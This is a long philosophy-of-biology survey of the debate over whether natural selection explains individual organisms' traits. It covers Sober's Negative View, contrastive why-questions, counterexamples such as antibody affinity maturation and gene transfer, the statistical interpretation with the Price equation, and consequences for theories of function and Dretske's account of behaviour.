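Birch tested the parents' genes by moving from the top left to the bottom left, where M doesn't exist. Witteveen objects that this case is irrelevant to a question that assumes M exists. When the parents have the pale gene and M exists, M is pale, so the parents' genes pass the test after all. Selection still fails it, because no move along either row changes M from dark to pale.

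Witteveen presents this as the original criterion with its assumption made explicit, but it seems more like a repair. Birch's version gives the wrong result about the parents' genes unless one adds "given that M exists". The repair is reasonable, though, and it does not help the case that selection explains the traits of individuals.

It doesn't help with the train, however, because the traveller exists whatever happens. Witteveen allows that the train case may be a real counterexample to the criterion as a general rule, but argues that selection is not like the strike. When two causes each guarantee the same result, removing one reveals the influence of the other. Once the line is clear, the strike decides whether the traveller reaches Paris. The moth is different, because even if no other cause guaranteed that M exists and is dark, selection against dark moths would either prevent M's birth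 or leave it dark.

Another reading of "given that M exists" makes selection look more important. Suppose the parents had a 1% chance of having the pale gene because of a mutation. If we learn that M exists, the probability that it is dark is 100% under strong selection against pale, 99% under no selection and 0% under strong selection against dark. So selection does affect the probability that M is dark given that M exists, whereas Razeto-Barry and Frick's equation treats that probability as the same with and without selection.

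This is a gap in the usual defence of the Negative View, but it probably doesn't save the Positive View. Sober's classroom has the same feature. If we learn that a girl is in the room, we can infer from the admission rule that she reads at third-grade level, and under a different rule we would have inferred something else. Both sides agree that the rule doesn't explain why she reads at that level. Likewise, we can infer from the facts about selection which colour M must have had in order to exist, but it doesn't follow that selection made M dark.

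### Testing O6

Witteveen accepts Strevens's recipe but argues that Birch misapplied it. The question about O6 assumes that O6 exists and has either AB or ab. If the two mutations had occurred in its line, O6 would either have had ab or not existed, whatever selection favoured. So the mutations make the difference between AB and ab, while different selection would only have allowed the mutated line to survive.

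For a simpler case, suppose a cook bakes a chocolate cake in a very hot oven. A lemon cake would have burned at that temperature, so for this cake to have been lemon, the cook would have needed a different mixture and a cooler oven. But if the cook chose the mixture without thinking about the oven, the temperature explains only why there is a cake at all, not why it is chocolate rather than lemon. On Birch's use of the recipe, the temperature would count as part of the explanation, because the most plausible way for the cake to have been lemon involves a different temperature.

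The recipe's first condition may be partly responsible. It requires an explanation of why O6 has AB, without mentioning the alternative, and such an explanation can include whatever kept O6's ancestors alive. Selection is included at this step and then counts as a switching event, although the final question is why O6 has AB rather than ab.

One could reply that selection still contributes something, since O6 could not have existed with ab unless selection had been different. Perhaps a complete answer should cover both O6's existence and its genes. Witteveen considers two readings of this suggestion, which a reviewer made. It may just combine two explanations, one of why O6 exists and another of why, given that it exists, it has AB. Sober would accept both. Or it may combine them into a single question, but then we would have to assume that O6 exists while also asking why it does.

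Witteveen's argument seems stronger, provided that the mutated organism is still O6. But the reply also removes Birch's solution to the chameleon problem. Given that this chameleon exists, with the genes it inherited, past selection makes no further difference to how well its body suits life in trees. Anyone who still feels that selection explains why its body suits life in trees may be asking a different question.

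### A whole fact or one contrast within it

Cheng, who sides with Witteveen against Birch, thinks this has happened throughout the debate. When we say that an individual has a trait, we rely on two further facts, that the individual exists and that there is such a type of trait. If either did not hold, the individual would not have the trait. Nanay argues that selection helps explain the first of these facts, and Neander argues that it helps explain the second. Each then concludes that selection helps explain the whole fact that the individual has the trait.

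For Sober's side, which asks only about the contrast, the individual's existence is part of the background, and explaining it does not help.

Cheng draws on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that a why-question has both a topic and a set of alternatives, which the wording may leave out. For example, "Why is the American flag still there?" may mean:

- Why is the American flag there rather than another country's?
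- Why is it there rather than somewhere else?
- Why is a flag there rather than some other object?

Cheng adds a fourth question: why is there such a situation at all, with the American flag still there, rather than no such situation?

"Why does O have A?" is ambiguous in the same way. If the alternatives are that O has B or some other trait, different selection would not have brought about any of them. If the only alternative is that O's having A does not occur, different selection could easily have brought that about by preventing O's birth. Nanay's first link is false on the first reading and true on the second. Cheng thinks which question to ask depends on our interests.

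Helgeson, who had already suggested that the two sides ask different questions, points out that anyone who thinks explanations always involve a contrast will respond to "Does selection explain why O has A?" with "As opposed to what?"

The diagnosis convincingly explains how Nanay and Sober came to talk past each other. But it makes Nanay's conclusion less interesting, because selection for the appendix also helps explain the whole fact that you exist and have a thumb.

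Cheng also does not think that separating the questions completely vindicates Sober. Cheng argues that in some biological cases, selection helps explain even why an existing individual has one trait rather than another.

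## Cases where selection changes an individual that already exists

In Sober's family tree, different selection could have prevented organism 4 from being born, but could not have given it the other trait, because selection acted on its parent's generation. But selection can also act on other things that affect an organism, such as its neighbours, its microbes or its own cells. If that selection had gone differently, the same organism might have had a different trait, and we would not need a theory of identity to recognise it as the same organism.

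Even defenders of the Negative View have allowed for some such cases. Helgeson restated Sober's argument in 2012 for genetic traits only, and allowed selection to change an organism's genotype only through its ancestors, "barring horizontal gene transfer". Cheng argues that such exceptions make the Negative View false even as an answer to Sober's own question.

### A trait that depends on the neighbours

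Lewens described such a case in the 2001 paper in which he criticised Matthen's receptacles. Some traits may develop normally only if a certain proportion of surrounding members of the species have the same trait, or some other trait. If selection maintains that proportion, it helps explain why an individual that grows up among them has the trait.

Suppose a young fish hatches into a shoal of 70 dark fish and 30 pale ones. The others inherit their colour, but this fish belongs to a rare strain that turns dark if at least 60% of its neighbours are dark and otherwise stays pale. Predators then eat 20 of the pale fish, which are easier to see. Dark fish now make up 70 of the 80 neighbours, or about 88%, and the young fish turns dark. If dark fish had been easier to see and predators had eaten 40 of them instead, only 30 of the 60 survivors would have been dark, and the young fish would have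 stayed pale.

Here selection acts on the neighbours of a fish that hatched before any of them died. The fish would therefore have existed either way, and it would have been pale if selection had favoured pale fish. So the case meets the simple counterfactual criterion, which every earlier example failed. It also meets the criterion with the condition Witteveen wanted to add, "given that the fish exists".

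Lewens did not think this refuted the Negative View, because he took its defenders to be talking only about genotypes, and the young fish has the same genes whichever colour it turns. McLoone replied in 2013 that most of them had written about traits in general, so Lewens's case refutes the view as they stated it. McLoone therefore restated the view as the claim that selection cannot explain why an individual has one allele, or version of a gene, rather than another.

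The restatement is a legitimate repair, but it doesn't directly cover the questions that began the dispute, about why a giraffe has a long neck and why you have a thumb. Under the restated view, the original answer applies only to traits that depend on genes alone.

### Microbes and borrowed genes

In Cheng's first counterexample, selection also affects an animal through its surroundings. The animal picks up a microbe after birth and lives with it from then on. The microbe comes in two types: B1, which gives the animal trait P1, and B2, which gives it trait P2. Selection has favoured B1, so the animal acquired B1 and has P1. If selection had strongly favoured B2, B1 would probably have died out, and the animal would have acquired B2 and had P2.

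In Cheng's example, the selection is among microbes and the individual is the animal. Cheng doesn't say when the selection happens, and whether the same animal would have existed with P2 depends on the timing. If B2 had replaced B1 centuries ago, the animal's ancestors would also have had P2 and might have lived and mated differently, so this animal might never have been born. The same animal is more likely to exist whichever type wins if the two types compete in the soil around the nest while the animal is very young.

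McLoone's restriction to alleles would still exclude this case, because the animal's own genes are the same with either microbe. Cheng's second counterexample targets this restricted view.

Bacteria can acquire genes from cells that are not their parents. In conjugation, for example, one bacterium passes DNA to another through direct contact. Cheng imagines a bacterium that received gene G this way from another species, in which selection had preserved G for many generations. If selection had eliminated G from that species, the bacterium would not have received it. So selection in the donor species helps explain why this bacterium has G rather than lacking it.

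Suppose a bacterium makes contact with one of 100 possible donors, chosen at random, and receives G if the donor has it. Selection can change this bacterium's odds of receiving G by changing how many of the donors have it, whereas in Neander's two-gene example, selection left the odds for any particular organism unchanged.

| | Selection favoured G | Selection opposed G |
|---|---|---|
| Donors with G | 90 | 10 |
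| Chance that *this* bacterium receives G | 90% | 10% |

Selection has changed the odds for a particular individual without affecting whether it exists.

Cheng reports two replies that McLoone gave when an anonymous referee raised the problem of gene transfer. One was that the Negative View assumes origin essentialism, so a bacterium that had not received G would have been a different bacterium. Cheng finds this far-fetched because G is a small and marginal part of the genome. Cheng compares the case to a virus inserting some of its genes into an *E. coli* cell, where nobody would call the virus the cell's parent.

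Origin essentialism concerns where an organism came from, and this bacterium came from the same parent cell whether or not it later received G. The everyday rule of tracing an individual back to the point where the histories separate also implies that it is the same bacterium in both, because it already existed when the donor arrived.

McLoone also replied that gene transfer is a rare exception, but it is not rare among microbes. Franklin-Hall (2010), in *Trashing Life's Tree*, describes how evidence of transfer between species has led some biologists to call the simple tree of life obsolete, because different parts of one organism's genome can have different histories. Even if transfer were rare, one real exception would refute a claim about what selection *cannot* explain.

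McLoone could have restricted the view again, to alleles that an organism inherits from its parents. The bacterium didn't inherit G, so it would no longer be a counterexample. This version is probably true, or at least as well supported as Sober's 1995 argument, which was already about inherited traits.

### Whether these are only developmental explanations

Witteveen thinks the Negative View needs no restriction to deal with Lewens's case. Witteveen calls the case a "selection-on-development" explanation, meaning a developmental explanation that has selection as one component. Everyone already agreed that developmental explanations can explain an individual's traits, and such an explanation may well include the state of a population. On this account, development rather than selection still explains why the individual has the trait.

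This point has some merit. The young fish turned dark because of what surrounded it as it grew. Moving fish between tanks to produce the same mixture would have had the same effect on its colour, without any selection.

Something else could have produced the mixture, but that doesn't show that selection didn't. The explanation also meets Helgeson's requirement that its two steps share the same contrast. Selection explains why most of the neighbours were dark, rather than half of them pale, and that same difference explains why the young fish is dark rather than pale. In the trolley example and Nanay's argument about the uncle, the contrast changes between the steps.

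Witteveen's own definition of the Negative View also seems to rule out the reply that this explanation is developmental. The definition covers every individual born in a population where there has been selection for one trait over another. In the shoal there was selection for dark over pale, and that selection helps explain why a fish born there is dark rather than pale. Even if the explanation is developmental, it still involves selection. An explanation can therefore be both, whereas the Negative View treats the two as alternatives.

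Cheng's examples are less of a problem for that definition as worded, because the selection takes place among microbes or in another species. However, bacteria also exchange genes with members of their own population. If selection in that population has made G common, and a bacterium born without G receives it from a neighbour, the definition again gives the wrong answer. "Development" is also a strained name for the change here, since the bacterium acquired a new gene from another cell.

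If "development" covers everything that happens to an organism during its life, Witteveen's claim holds only because any case in which selection changed an existing organism would count as development by definition. So the claim seems to rename the exception. It still includes the useful observation that selection in these cases affects what an organism encounters during its life, not what it inherited.

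### Selection inside one body

Cheng's third counterexample is a male mouse that has many offspring, all of them daughters. A gene on his X chromosome produces a molecule that prevents sperm without the gene from maturing. Sperm normally carry either an X or a Y chromosome, and the Y has no copy of the gene, so only sperm with an X mature. The mouse is fictional, but biologists have found similar genes in fruit flies. They call this meiotic drive, after meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. They usually regard it as selection among genes.

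Cheng concludes that selection for the gene helps explain why the mouse fathers only daughters. Whether this is right depends on which selection one means. The gene may have become common because it destroyed rival sperm in the mouse's ancestors, but that doesn't explain why this mouse has it rather than lacking it, for the reasons Sober gave. The example works better if the selection is the destruction of sperm in the mouse's own body. If something had blocked the molecule, the same mouse, with the same gene, would have fathered sons as well.

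The mouse whose offspring are all daughters is still the least persuasive of the three cases, because the trait nearly just describes the result of selection. "All his offspring are daughters" resembles "All the children in the room read at third-grade level". In the mouse's case, selection explains the make-up of a group that belongs to one individual. But the resemblance also suggests that a fact about a group can be a fact about an individual.

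Antibodies provide a better case, and a real one. Antibodies are proteins that attach to invaders such as viruses, and white blood cells called B cells make them. Each B cell makes antibodies of essentially one design. During an infection, the B cells whose antibodies fit the invader begin to multiply, and many of them go through a further process, mostly in the lymph nodes and spleen:

1. As the cells divide, the genes for their antibodies mutate roughly a million times faster than genes normally do.
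2. The cells compete to capture pieces of the invader, and those with better-fitting antibodies capture more.
3. Other immune cells give survival signals to the cells that have captured the most, while many of the rest die.
4. Some of the survivors divide and mutate again.

After a few weeks, the patient's antibodies bind the pathogen much more tightly than the early ones. Immunologists call this process affinity maturation. It meets all three of Lewontin's conditions, since the B cells differ, the differences affect how well they survive and multiply, and daughter cells inherit them. It is also cumulative in Neander's sense, because the cells that survive one round determine which new antibodies are likely to arise in the next.

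The individual in this case is the patient, who existed before the infection. If B cells had survived equally well regardless of their antibodies, the same patient would have ended up with weaker antibodies. Selection therefore helps explain why this patient has strong antibodies rather than weak ones. This explanation doesn't depend on whether the patient could have had different parents.

Sober's reasoning still applies to the cells. If we ignore new mutations, strong binders spread as the dark organisms did, without any cell changing from weak to strong. But the patient has changed, because a larger share of these cells now binds strongly.

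### Habits and their first occurrence

Psychologists have long compared learning to selection in a similar way. In operant conditioning, an animal repeats behaviour that has had good consequences. B. F. Skinner, who developed the theory, compared this to natural selection, with actions in place of organisms. (Reinforcement learning, a way of training neural networks by reward, follows a similar principle.) In *Selection as a Domain-General Evolutionary Process*, Simon and Hessen likewise describe an organism's behaviour as the result of selection both during its life and across generations.

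Suppose a rat gets food whenever it presses a lever, and comes to press it often. If it had been fed for turning in circles instead, the same rat would have formed a different habit. Conditioning explains why this rat presses often rather than seldom, but the rat had to press the lever once before food could reward pressing. Skinner called the difficulty of explaining that first press "the problem of the first instance."

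The philosopher Terry Smith argued in *Behavior and Philosophy* in 2019 that selection faces the same problem when a trait is simply present or absent. It can explain how such a trait spreads but not how it first appears. Smith made an exception for traits that vary by degree. If the rat gets food only for its hardest presses, it may gradually come to press harder than ever before, and the rewards help explain the first press of that strength.

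In comments published in 2020, Sober praised the discussion of Skinner in Smith's paper but thought the paper was mistaken about whether natural selection can solve the problem, which he described as explaining why a trait goes from having no instances in a population to having some. Other commentators disagreed about the source of new behaviour. *First Instances in Phylogenic and Ontogenic Selection* (Stahlman and Catania, 2020) holds that first instances are prerequisites for selection and not examples of it. François Tonneau argued that Smith's account fails even for simple cases of graded behaviour.

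Whether conditioning can explain the rat's first press is Neander's creation question applied to actions. Even if it can't, conditioning can still explain why the rat now has the habit, which is a trait of an individual.

### Parts and wholes

The rat, the patient and the mouse have something in common. In each case selection acts among things that belong to an individual, and the individual's trait depends on which of them survive or recur. Let *W* be the whole and *s* the actual selection among its parts, with *s*\* as an alternative. Let *m* be the resulting make-up of the parts, and *f* the way in which *W*'s trait depends on it. Selection among the parts meets Sober's test for explaining why *W* has trait *T* rather than *T*\* when

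$$W \text{ exists under both } s \text{ and } s^{*}, \qquad f(m_{s}) = T, \qquad f(m_{s^{*}}) = T^{*}$$

Sober could accept all of this, because he always held that selection explains the make-up of populations, and a patient's B cells are a population. But then "populations, not individuals" is a misleading summary of his view, because the same thing can be both a population and an individual. In these cases, selection does not explain why any particular part of the individual has one trait rather than another.

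The conditions also exclude many explanations. For example, selection among B cells can't explain the patient's eye colour, because eye colour doesn't depend on which of those cells survive. But the selection need not be among an individual's parts. The examples of the young fish and the bacterium show this, since their neighbours were never parts of them.

The selection that mattered for your thumb took place among your ancestors, not within your body, and Sober's argument still applies there. As an embryo's hand forms, the cells between the fingers die and the fingers separate. This isn't selection, because those cells die because of where they are, not because they differ genetically from the cells that survive.

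## Whether selection is a cause or a statistical summary

Sober and his critics usually assume that selection is a cause, but disagree about what it causes. Sober thinks it changes the make-up of populations, while Neander thinks it also helps produce the genotypes that later individuals inherit. In *The Nature of Selection*, Sober compared selection, mutation and drift to the forces of physics, which together determine a body's path.

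Two papers published in 2002 rejected the assumption that selection is a cause. On the statistical view, the causes of evolution are the births, matings and deaths of individual organisms, and "selection" describes a pattern in these events. If that is right, selection causes neither the make-up of a population nor the traits of individuals.

The people who proposed this view had earlier disagreed about whether selection explains the traits of individuals. Walsh defended the Negative View in 1998, Matthen defended the Positive View a year later, and Lewens then criticised Matthen.

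### Births, deaths and their pattern

In *The Trials of Life*, Walsh, Lewens and Ariew (2002) mainly argued against comparing natural selection to a force. Suppose you toss a fair coin ten times and get six heads. Each toss landed as it did because of the flick of your thumb, the air and the table. No force pushed the total towards five, and no other force pushed it up to six. You might say that you expected five heads and chance added one, but you would be describing all ten tosses together.

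On the statistical view, selection is the change we should expect in a population, given how fit its various members are, and drift is the difference between that and what actually happens. Walsh and colleagues conclude that when we explain a change by selection, we appeal to the population's statistical structure, not to causes acting on the individuals within it. Similarly, we can explain why one town has more funerals than another by pointing out that its residents are older, without citing the cause of anyone's death.

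The paper briefly applies this to the dispute about individuals. If selection explains only through a population's statistical structure, it can explain why a trait became more common, but the explanation doesn't involve anything that happened to a particular organism.

Matthen and Ariew reached a similar view in "Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection" (2002) by separating two meanings of fitness. Vernacular fitness is the advantage an organism gets from its traits, such as being hard for predators to see. Predictive fitness is the number that goes into the biologist's formula. In the population of ten dark and ninety pale organisms, the predictive fitnesses are 2 and 1, and the formula gives the same answer whatever kind of advantage accounts for them.

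The same calculation works for money. Suppose one bank account holds £10 and doubles in a year, while another holds £90 and pays no interest. The first account's share of the money rises from 10% to about 18%, just as the share of dark organisms did. Nobody would think that a force called selection had acted on the accounts in addition to the interest.

### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price published a very general description of such changes in 1970. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes it as

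$$W\,\Delta Z = \mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i) + \mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)$$

Here *z*ᵢ is the trait of organism *i*, set at 1 for dark and 0 for pale, and *w*ᵢ is its number of offspring. *W* is the average number of offspring, and Δ*Z* is the change in the average trait, here the change in the share of dark organisms. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if organisms with a higher *z* tend to leave more offspring. E is an average over the population, and Δ*z*ᵢ is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its offspring. Biologists usually label the covariance "natural selection" and the other term "transmission bias".

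Ten organisms leave two offspring each and ninety leave one, so *W* is 1.1. The covariance is the average of *w* times *z*, minus the product of their separate averages:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i) = (0.1 \times 2) - (1.1 \times 0.1) = 0.09$$

The transmission term is zero, because offspring always have their parent's colour. So

$$\Delta Z = \frac{0.09}{1.1} \approx 0.082$$

and the share of dark organisms rises from 10% to about 18.2%, as before.

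These figures, including the covariance of 0.09, would be the same whatever the reason the dark organisms left more offspring. Predators may have overlooked them. Their colour may have made no difference, but they also carried a gene that protected them from a disease. Or they may just have been standing where food turned up. *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* accordingly treats the equation as mathematically sound, but notes that biologists typically add a causal interpretation by taking its terms to correspond to distinct causes.

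A version of the equation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Samir Okasha does separate selection from luck. It splits each organism's number of offspring into the number one should have expected and the deviation from it. But the offspring counts alone don't determine what one should have expected:

| | Colour made the difference | Dark organisms were lucky |
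|---|---|---|
| Expected offspring of a dark organism | 2 | 1.1 |
| Expected offspring of a pale organism | 1 | 1.1 |
| Covariance due to selection | 0.09 | 0 |
| Covariance due to drift | 0 | 0.09 |

To choose between the two columns, a biologist has to know something about the organisms that isn't in the equation.

In 2017, Walsh, Ariew and Matthen described an example with two types of organism. One type leaves six offspring in a warm year and four in a cold one, the other does the reverse, and warm and cold years are equally likely. This looks like selection, because in any given year one type leaves more offspring than the other, but it also looks like drift, because neither type does better in the long run. They took this as a sign that the line between selection and drift is partly arbitrary.

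The encyclopedia accepts this point for the Price equation, where the weather may be included in the expected number of offspring or treated as luck, depending on whether the person using the equation can predict it. But in models like the formula for the new share of dark organisms, the weather has to count as selection, because treating it as drift gives false predictions. If a large population starts with equal numbers of the two types, a warm year raises the first type's share to 60% and a cold year lowers it to 40%, whereas drift would most likely have left it close to 50%. The entry also criticizes defenders of the statistical view for rarely analysing their examples with such models.

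The amount of selection even differs between these models and the Price equation. For the dark and pale organisms, the covariance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share that is dark. It starts at 0.09, would be 0.25 if half the population were dark, and is below 0.01 after ten generations, when nearly all of them are, even though a dark organism has twice as many offspring as a pale one throughout.

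The encyclopedia suggests one way to reconcile the two: treating the covariance as a measure of how much influence selection has had, not as selection itself. This seems logically right to me, but it weakens the statistical view, because a statistic can summarise the effects of a real cause, as an insurer's tables do for the effects of smoking on a population.

### Walsh on adaptation and development

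Walsh had already argued in "Chasing Shadows" (2000) that selection does not causally explain adaptations. The suitability of a chameleon's tongue for catching flies is a fact about an individual, whereas selection is a change in a population that results from what happens to the individuals in it. For example, the spread of long legs through Darwin's wolf pack is the sum of many separate births and deaths, so on this account selection cannot produce the wolves' legs.

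This argument is convincing within one generation, where Martínez and Moya agree that causes run only upwards, from genes to bodies. It is less convincing over many generations, because the make-up of the pack in one generation affects what the next one inherits. Walsh could reply that the cubs inherit their legs from particular wolves, not from the make-up of the pack.

In "Fit and Diversity" (2003), Walsh argued that explaining adaptive evolution takes two theories. Selection explains it by the statistical structure of populations, while development explains its causes in individuals. Both are needed to explain why populations consist of organisms that suit their surroundings. Development matters because organisms adjust as they grow. A plant in deep shade, for example, may grow broader and thinner leaves than it would in the sun.

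Birch objected that a human baby is just as adjustable as a chameleon but would never become good at catching flies. Walsh can answer that a chameleon embryo starts with different genes. But to explain why chameleons have those genes, we have to go back to which of their ancestors lived and died, which is the history Neander calls selection.

### The willow leaf beetles

The best-known causal reply is Millstein's "Natural Selection as a Population-Level Causal Process" (2006). Millstein's later "Natural Selection and Causal Productivity" separates the question of whether selection belongs to populations or to organisms from the question of whether it is a causal process or only a summary of what happens at a lower level. Millstein answers that it is a causal process that belongs to populations.

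The main example is a willow leaf beetle, *Chrysomela aeneicollis*, from the mountains of California. The biologists Nathan Rank and Elizabeth Dahlhoff studied its gene for PGI, an enzyme that cells use to break down sugar. One version of the gene, PGI-1, is more common in the colder north of the beetle's California range, and another, PGI-4, is more common in the warmer south. In an area between them, where both versions occur, PGI-1 became more common between 1988 and 1996, after the weather turned colder and wetter.

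These figures are only a pattern by themselves. But the biologists also found that beetles with different versions respond differently to temperature. For instance, their cells make different amounts of a protein that protects against heat damage. This gives a physical reason for the change in frequency, which a covariance would not. The evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide, since nobody cooled one valley and compared it with an identical one left alone.

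Millstein thinks the cause in such a case is the physical difference between the beetles, which isn't a property of any one beetle. If every beetle in a valley had PGI-1, each would cope with the cold just as well, but PGI-1 couldn't become more common there. To explain the change in the real valley, we have to mention that it contained both sorts of beetle.

In 2005 Kenneth Reisman and Forber used experiments to argue that evolution has population-level causes. In the 1950s Dobzhansky and Olga Pavlovsky started ten populations of fruit flies with about 4,000 flies each and ten with 20 each, all from the same mixed stock. The populations with few founders later differed more from one another. The experiment was about drift, but it shows that experimenters can change how populations evolve by changing the number of founders, which is not a property of any single fly.

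A defender of the statistical view may say that anyone who changes a population does so by adding, removing or altering individuals, and that the individuals do all the causing. Sober and the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro replied in 2007 that it is a mistake to test whether selection has effects by trying to change it while keeping everything about the individuals the same, because that is impossible. By the same test, the temperature of a gas would have no effect on its pressure, since the temperature can't change while every molecule keeps moving as before.

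The philosopher Stuart Glennan took a middle position in 2009, holding that facts about a population can be *relevant* to how it evolves, but that only interactions between individuals *produce* the changes. Millstein answered that populations produce changes too, using the philosopher Wesley Salmon's test that a real causal process can carry a mark. A car that scrapes a wall keeps the dent as it drives on, but if its shadow bends as it passes over a post, the shadow soon regains its shape. A population seems more like the car, because if a cold winter kills many of the PGI-4 beetles, the next generation starts from the altered mix.

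Others think selection is a cause, but at the level of individuals. Bourrat's *Evolution is About Populations, But Its Causes are About Individuals* (2019) names Glennan, Jun Otsuka, Frédéric Bouchard and Alexander Rosenberg among those who hold this view. Bourrat thinks it depends on the case. If predators hunt for whichever colour is more common, a dark organism's chances of surviving depend on the make-up of the population, so it makes sense to speak of a population-level cause. In the example of the dark and pale organisms, each dark one leaves two offspring however many others are dark, so there is less reason to speak of a population-level cause.

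### What each view implies for Sober and Neander

On the statistical view, Sober's conclusion follows easily, since something that causes nothing can't cause an organism to have one trait rather than another. But the view also conflicts with his claim that selection explains why organism 3 had two offspring and organism 2 had none. If the statistical view is right, whatever happened to those two organisms explains the difference, and selection only describes the result. Selection would still explain the make-up of populations, though not by causing it.

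Neander seems to lose more, because her argument traces the causes of your thumb back to selection among your ancestors. But she could restate it without the word "selection". In her two-gene example, A2 spread because it helped one bearer after another to survive and reproduce. Those individual successes are causes on anyone's view, and they made the combination of A2 and B2 more likely.

Sober's reply can be restated just as easily, as the claim that organism 3's early death would have prevented organism 4's birth rather than given it B. So can the cases where selection does change an existing individual. A defender of the statistical view can say that the deaths of particular B cells, not selection, gave the patient stronger antibodies, and that those deaths still explain why they are strong rather than weak.

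Millstein's view that selection is a population-level cause doesn't settle the dispute either, because such a cause can affect individuals. A bank run involves many depositors and can ruin one of them. In the shoal, the mix of neighbours turned a young fish dark. So even if selection is a population-level cause, it may affect individuals, but whether it explains an individual's trait still depends on whether that individual would have had a different trait without it.

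## What the dispute means for functions, mental content and moral beliefs

Philosophers often use selection to answer questions about individuals, such as what your heart is for, why a bacterium swims downwards, or whether you should trust your moral beliefs. If the Negative View is right, some of these arguments may be mistaken, because they need selection to explain why a particular individual has a trait rather than lacking it. The view doesn't threaten arguments that only use selection to explain why a trait exists or is common.

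### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the difference lies in why the heart is there. On Wright's account, the function of X is to do Z if two things are true:

1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

The heart is there because it pumps blood, not because it makes a thumping sound. In *Functions* (1993), Godfrey-Smith credits Wright's article with reorienting the whole debate and regards much of the later literature as refining its idea.

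Cummins agreed that the heart isn't there because it thumps, but added that it isn't there because it pumps either. Any sense of "because" in which it is would need explaining as much as "function" does. In Cummins's example, a sundial's pointer is there because it casts a shadow that tells the time, but this is true only because somebody put it there for that reason. Suppose the "sundial" is really a piece of a ruined building that fell and stuck upright in a mosaic, and local people have told the time by it for centuries. Telling the time may now be its function, but that isn't why it is there. Nobody put hearts into animals for a reason, so Cummins thought Wright's kind of explanation doesn't apply to hearts.

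Cummins suspected that philosophers had mistaken evidence for explanation. If a plant is photosynthesising, we can infer that it contains chlorophyll. Similarly, we can work out a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain its height.

Neander's repair starts from an ambiguity in "X is there", where X could be your heart or hearts in general. Your heart had to be there before it could pump, so its pumping can't explain why you have it. But earlier hearts kept their owners alive to reproduce by pumping blood, which helps explain why there are so many animals with hearts today. In *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), Neander accordingly defends the view that a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection selected it. The function belongs first to the trait type, and your heart has it because it is a token of that type. Your heart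 would therefore still have the function if it were too damaged to pump.

In a standard formulation by Buller, a current token of a trait has the function of producing a certain effect if there was once selection for that trait because it produced effects of that kind. A token thus gets its function from past selection for the type. Sober could accept this, since it doesn't require selection to explain why you have a heart rather than lack one.

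The two readings are easy to confuse, however. In *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, García-Valdecasas and Deacon criticise theories of this kind, which they describe as holding that a trait's function is the effect of past traits of its type that contributed to "its current existence". "Its" could refer to the type or to an individual trait, such as your heart, and only the second reading would bring in the dispute about individuals.

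Cummins is closer to Neander here than he seems. He allowed that selection may explain why there are single-celled organisms with contractile vacuoles, which is all that Neander's theory needs. But he denied that biologists attribute functions to explain why organisms with a given trait exist. On his view, they do so to explain what a whole organism can do. For example, the function of a pigeon's wings helps explain how it flies. He thought the wings would still have that function even if flying stopped helping pigeons survive. Godfrey-Smith thinks biology has room for both notions of function.

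Buller prefers a weaker version of Neander's theory, which requires only that the trait's effect helped the organism's ancestors to reproduce and so pass the trait on. The trait need not have beaten any alternatives, so it could have a function even if it never had a rival. There would then be no question of why it prevailed rather than a rival, even in the population.

Even the claim about types may be too strong. Christie, Brusse and colleagues, in *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?*, object that defenders of the theory have relied on a simple picture in which a trait spreads because it benefits its owners. Suppose predators hunt whichever colour is more common, so that dark organisms settle at 40% of a population. Being hard to see benefits each dark organism, but that benefit alone doesn't explain why the figure is 40% and not 90%. Christie and colleagues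 think a better theory would have to be based much more closely on how biologists explain such outcomes. Their objection is a problem for selected-effect functions whichever side is right about individuals.

### What makes a cat run to its dish

The philosopher Fred Dretske had a harder task than Wright, because he wanted to explain the behaviour of particular animals. *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig 1993) introduces the problem with the example of Ludwig raising an arm to turn on a computer. Presumably there is a complete explanation of that movement in terms of nerves and muscles, so it is hard to see what a desire to write a paper could add.

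Dretske's answer, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), was to separate what triggers a movement from what set up the connection between the trigger and the movement. A fall in temperature triggers a thermostat to turn on the heating, but an electrician's work explains why it turns on the heating rather than the lights. Dretske thought that the meaning of a brain state could similarly explain why the state produces one movement rather than another.

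Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, illustrates this with a cat named Zoey. The steps are:

1. Some state of the kitten's brain reliably occurs when someone pours food into her dish. In Dretske's terms, the state indicates that sound, as a fuel gauge indicates how much fuel is in the tank.
2. The kitten sometimes happens to go to the dish after the sound, and finds food there.
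3. Her brain connects the state to running to the dish, so that the state becomes a switch for that behaviour.
4. The state now has the *function* of indicating the sound. If someone pours marbles and Zoey comes running, the state has misrepresented what is happening.

The connection formed because the state indicated that food was being poured. If the state had occurred at random, running to the dish would seldom have brought Zoey food, and the same kitten would probably not have formed the habit. So what the state indicated helps explain why she runs rather than stays where she is.

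Richardson also describes bacteria in northern oceans that are born with a magnetic sensor. They swim towards magnetic north, which takes them down, away from surface water with enough oxygen to kill them. (A magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths.) Here too, an internal state indicates something useful and controls a movement. But a bacterium inherits this connection from its parent. If magnetic north had led upwards, bacteria with this wiring would have died out, and this particular bacterium would probably never have existed, rather than existing with wiring that made it swim the other way.

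Dretske held that content an animal acquires by learning can explain its behaviour, but content fixed by natural selection can't. Like Sober, who argued that selection explains only the make-up of populations, he thought selection explains why there are animals with a certain wiring, but not why any one of them has it. Learning can explain why an individual has its wiring, because it changes an animal that already exists.

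Neander's reply follows from the Positive View. *Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology* reports Neander's argument that cumulative selection is a cause of an individual's traits. If so, it helps explain how an animal's nervous system is wired, and innate content explains behaviour after all.

This is a reasonable account of where an innate connection between a sensor and a movement came from. But Dretske asked why a state produces this movement rather than another. Neander's argument has the same difficulty with that question as with thumbs, because different selection would have produced a different animal instead of giving this one different wiring.

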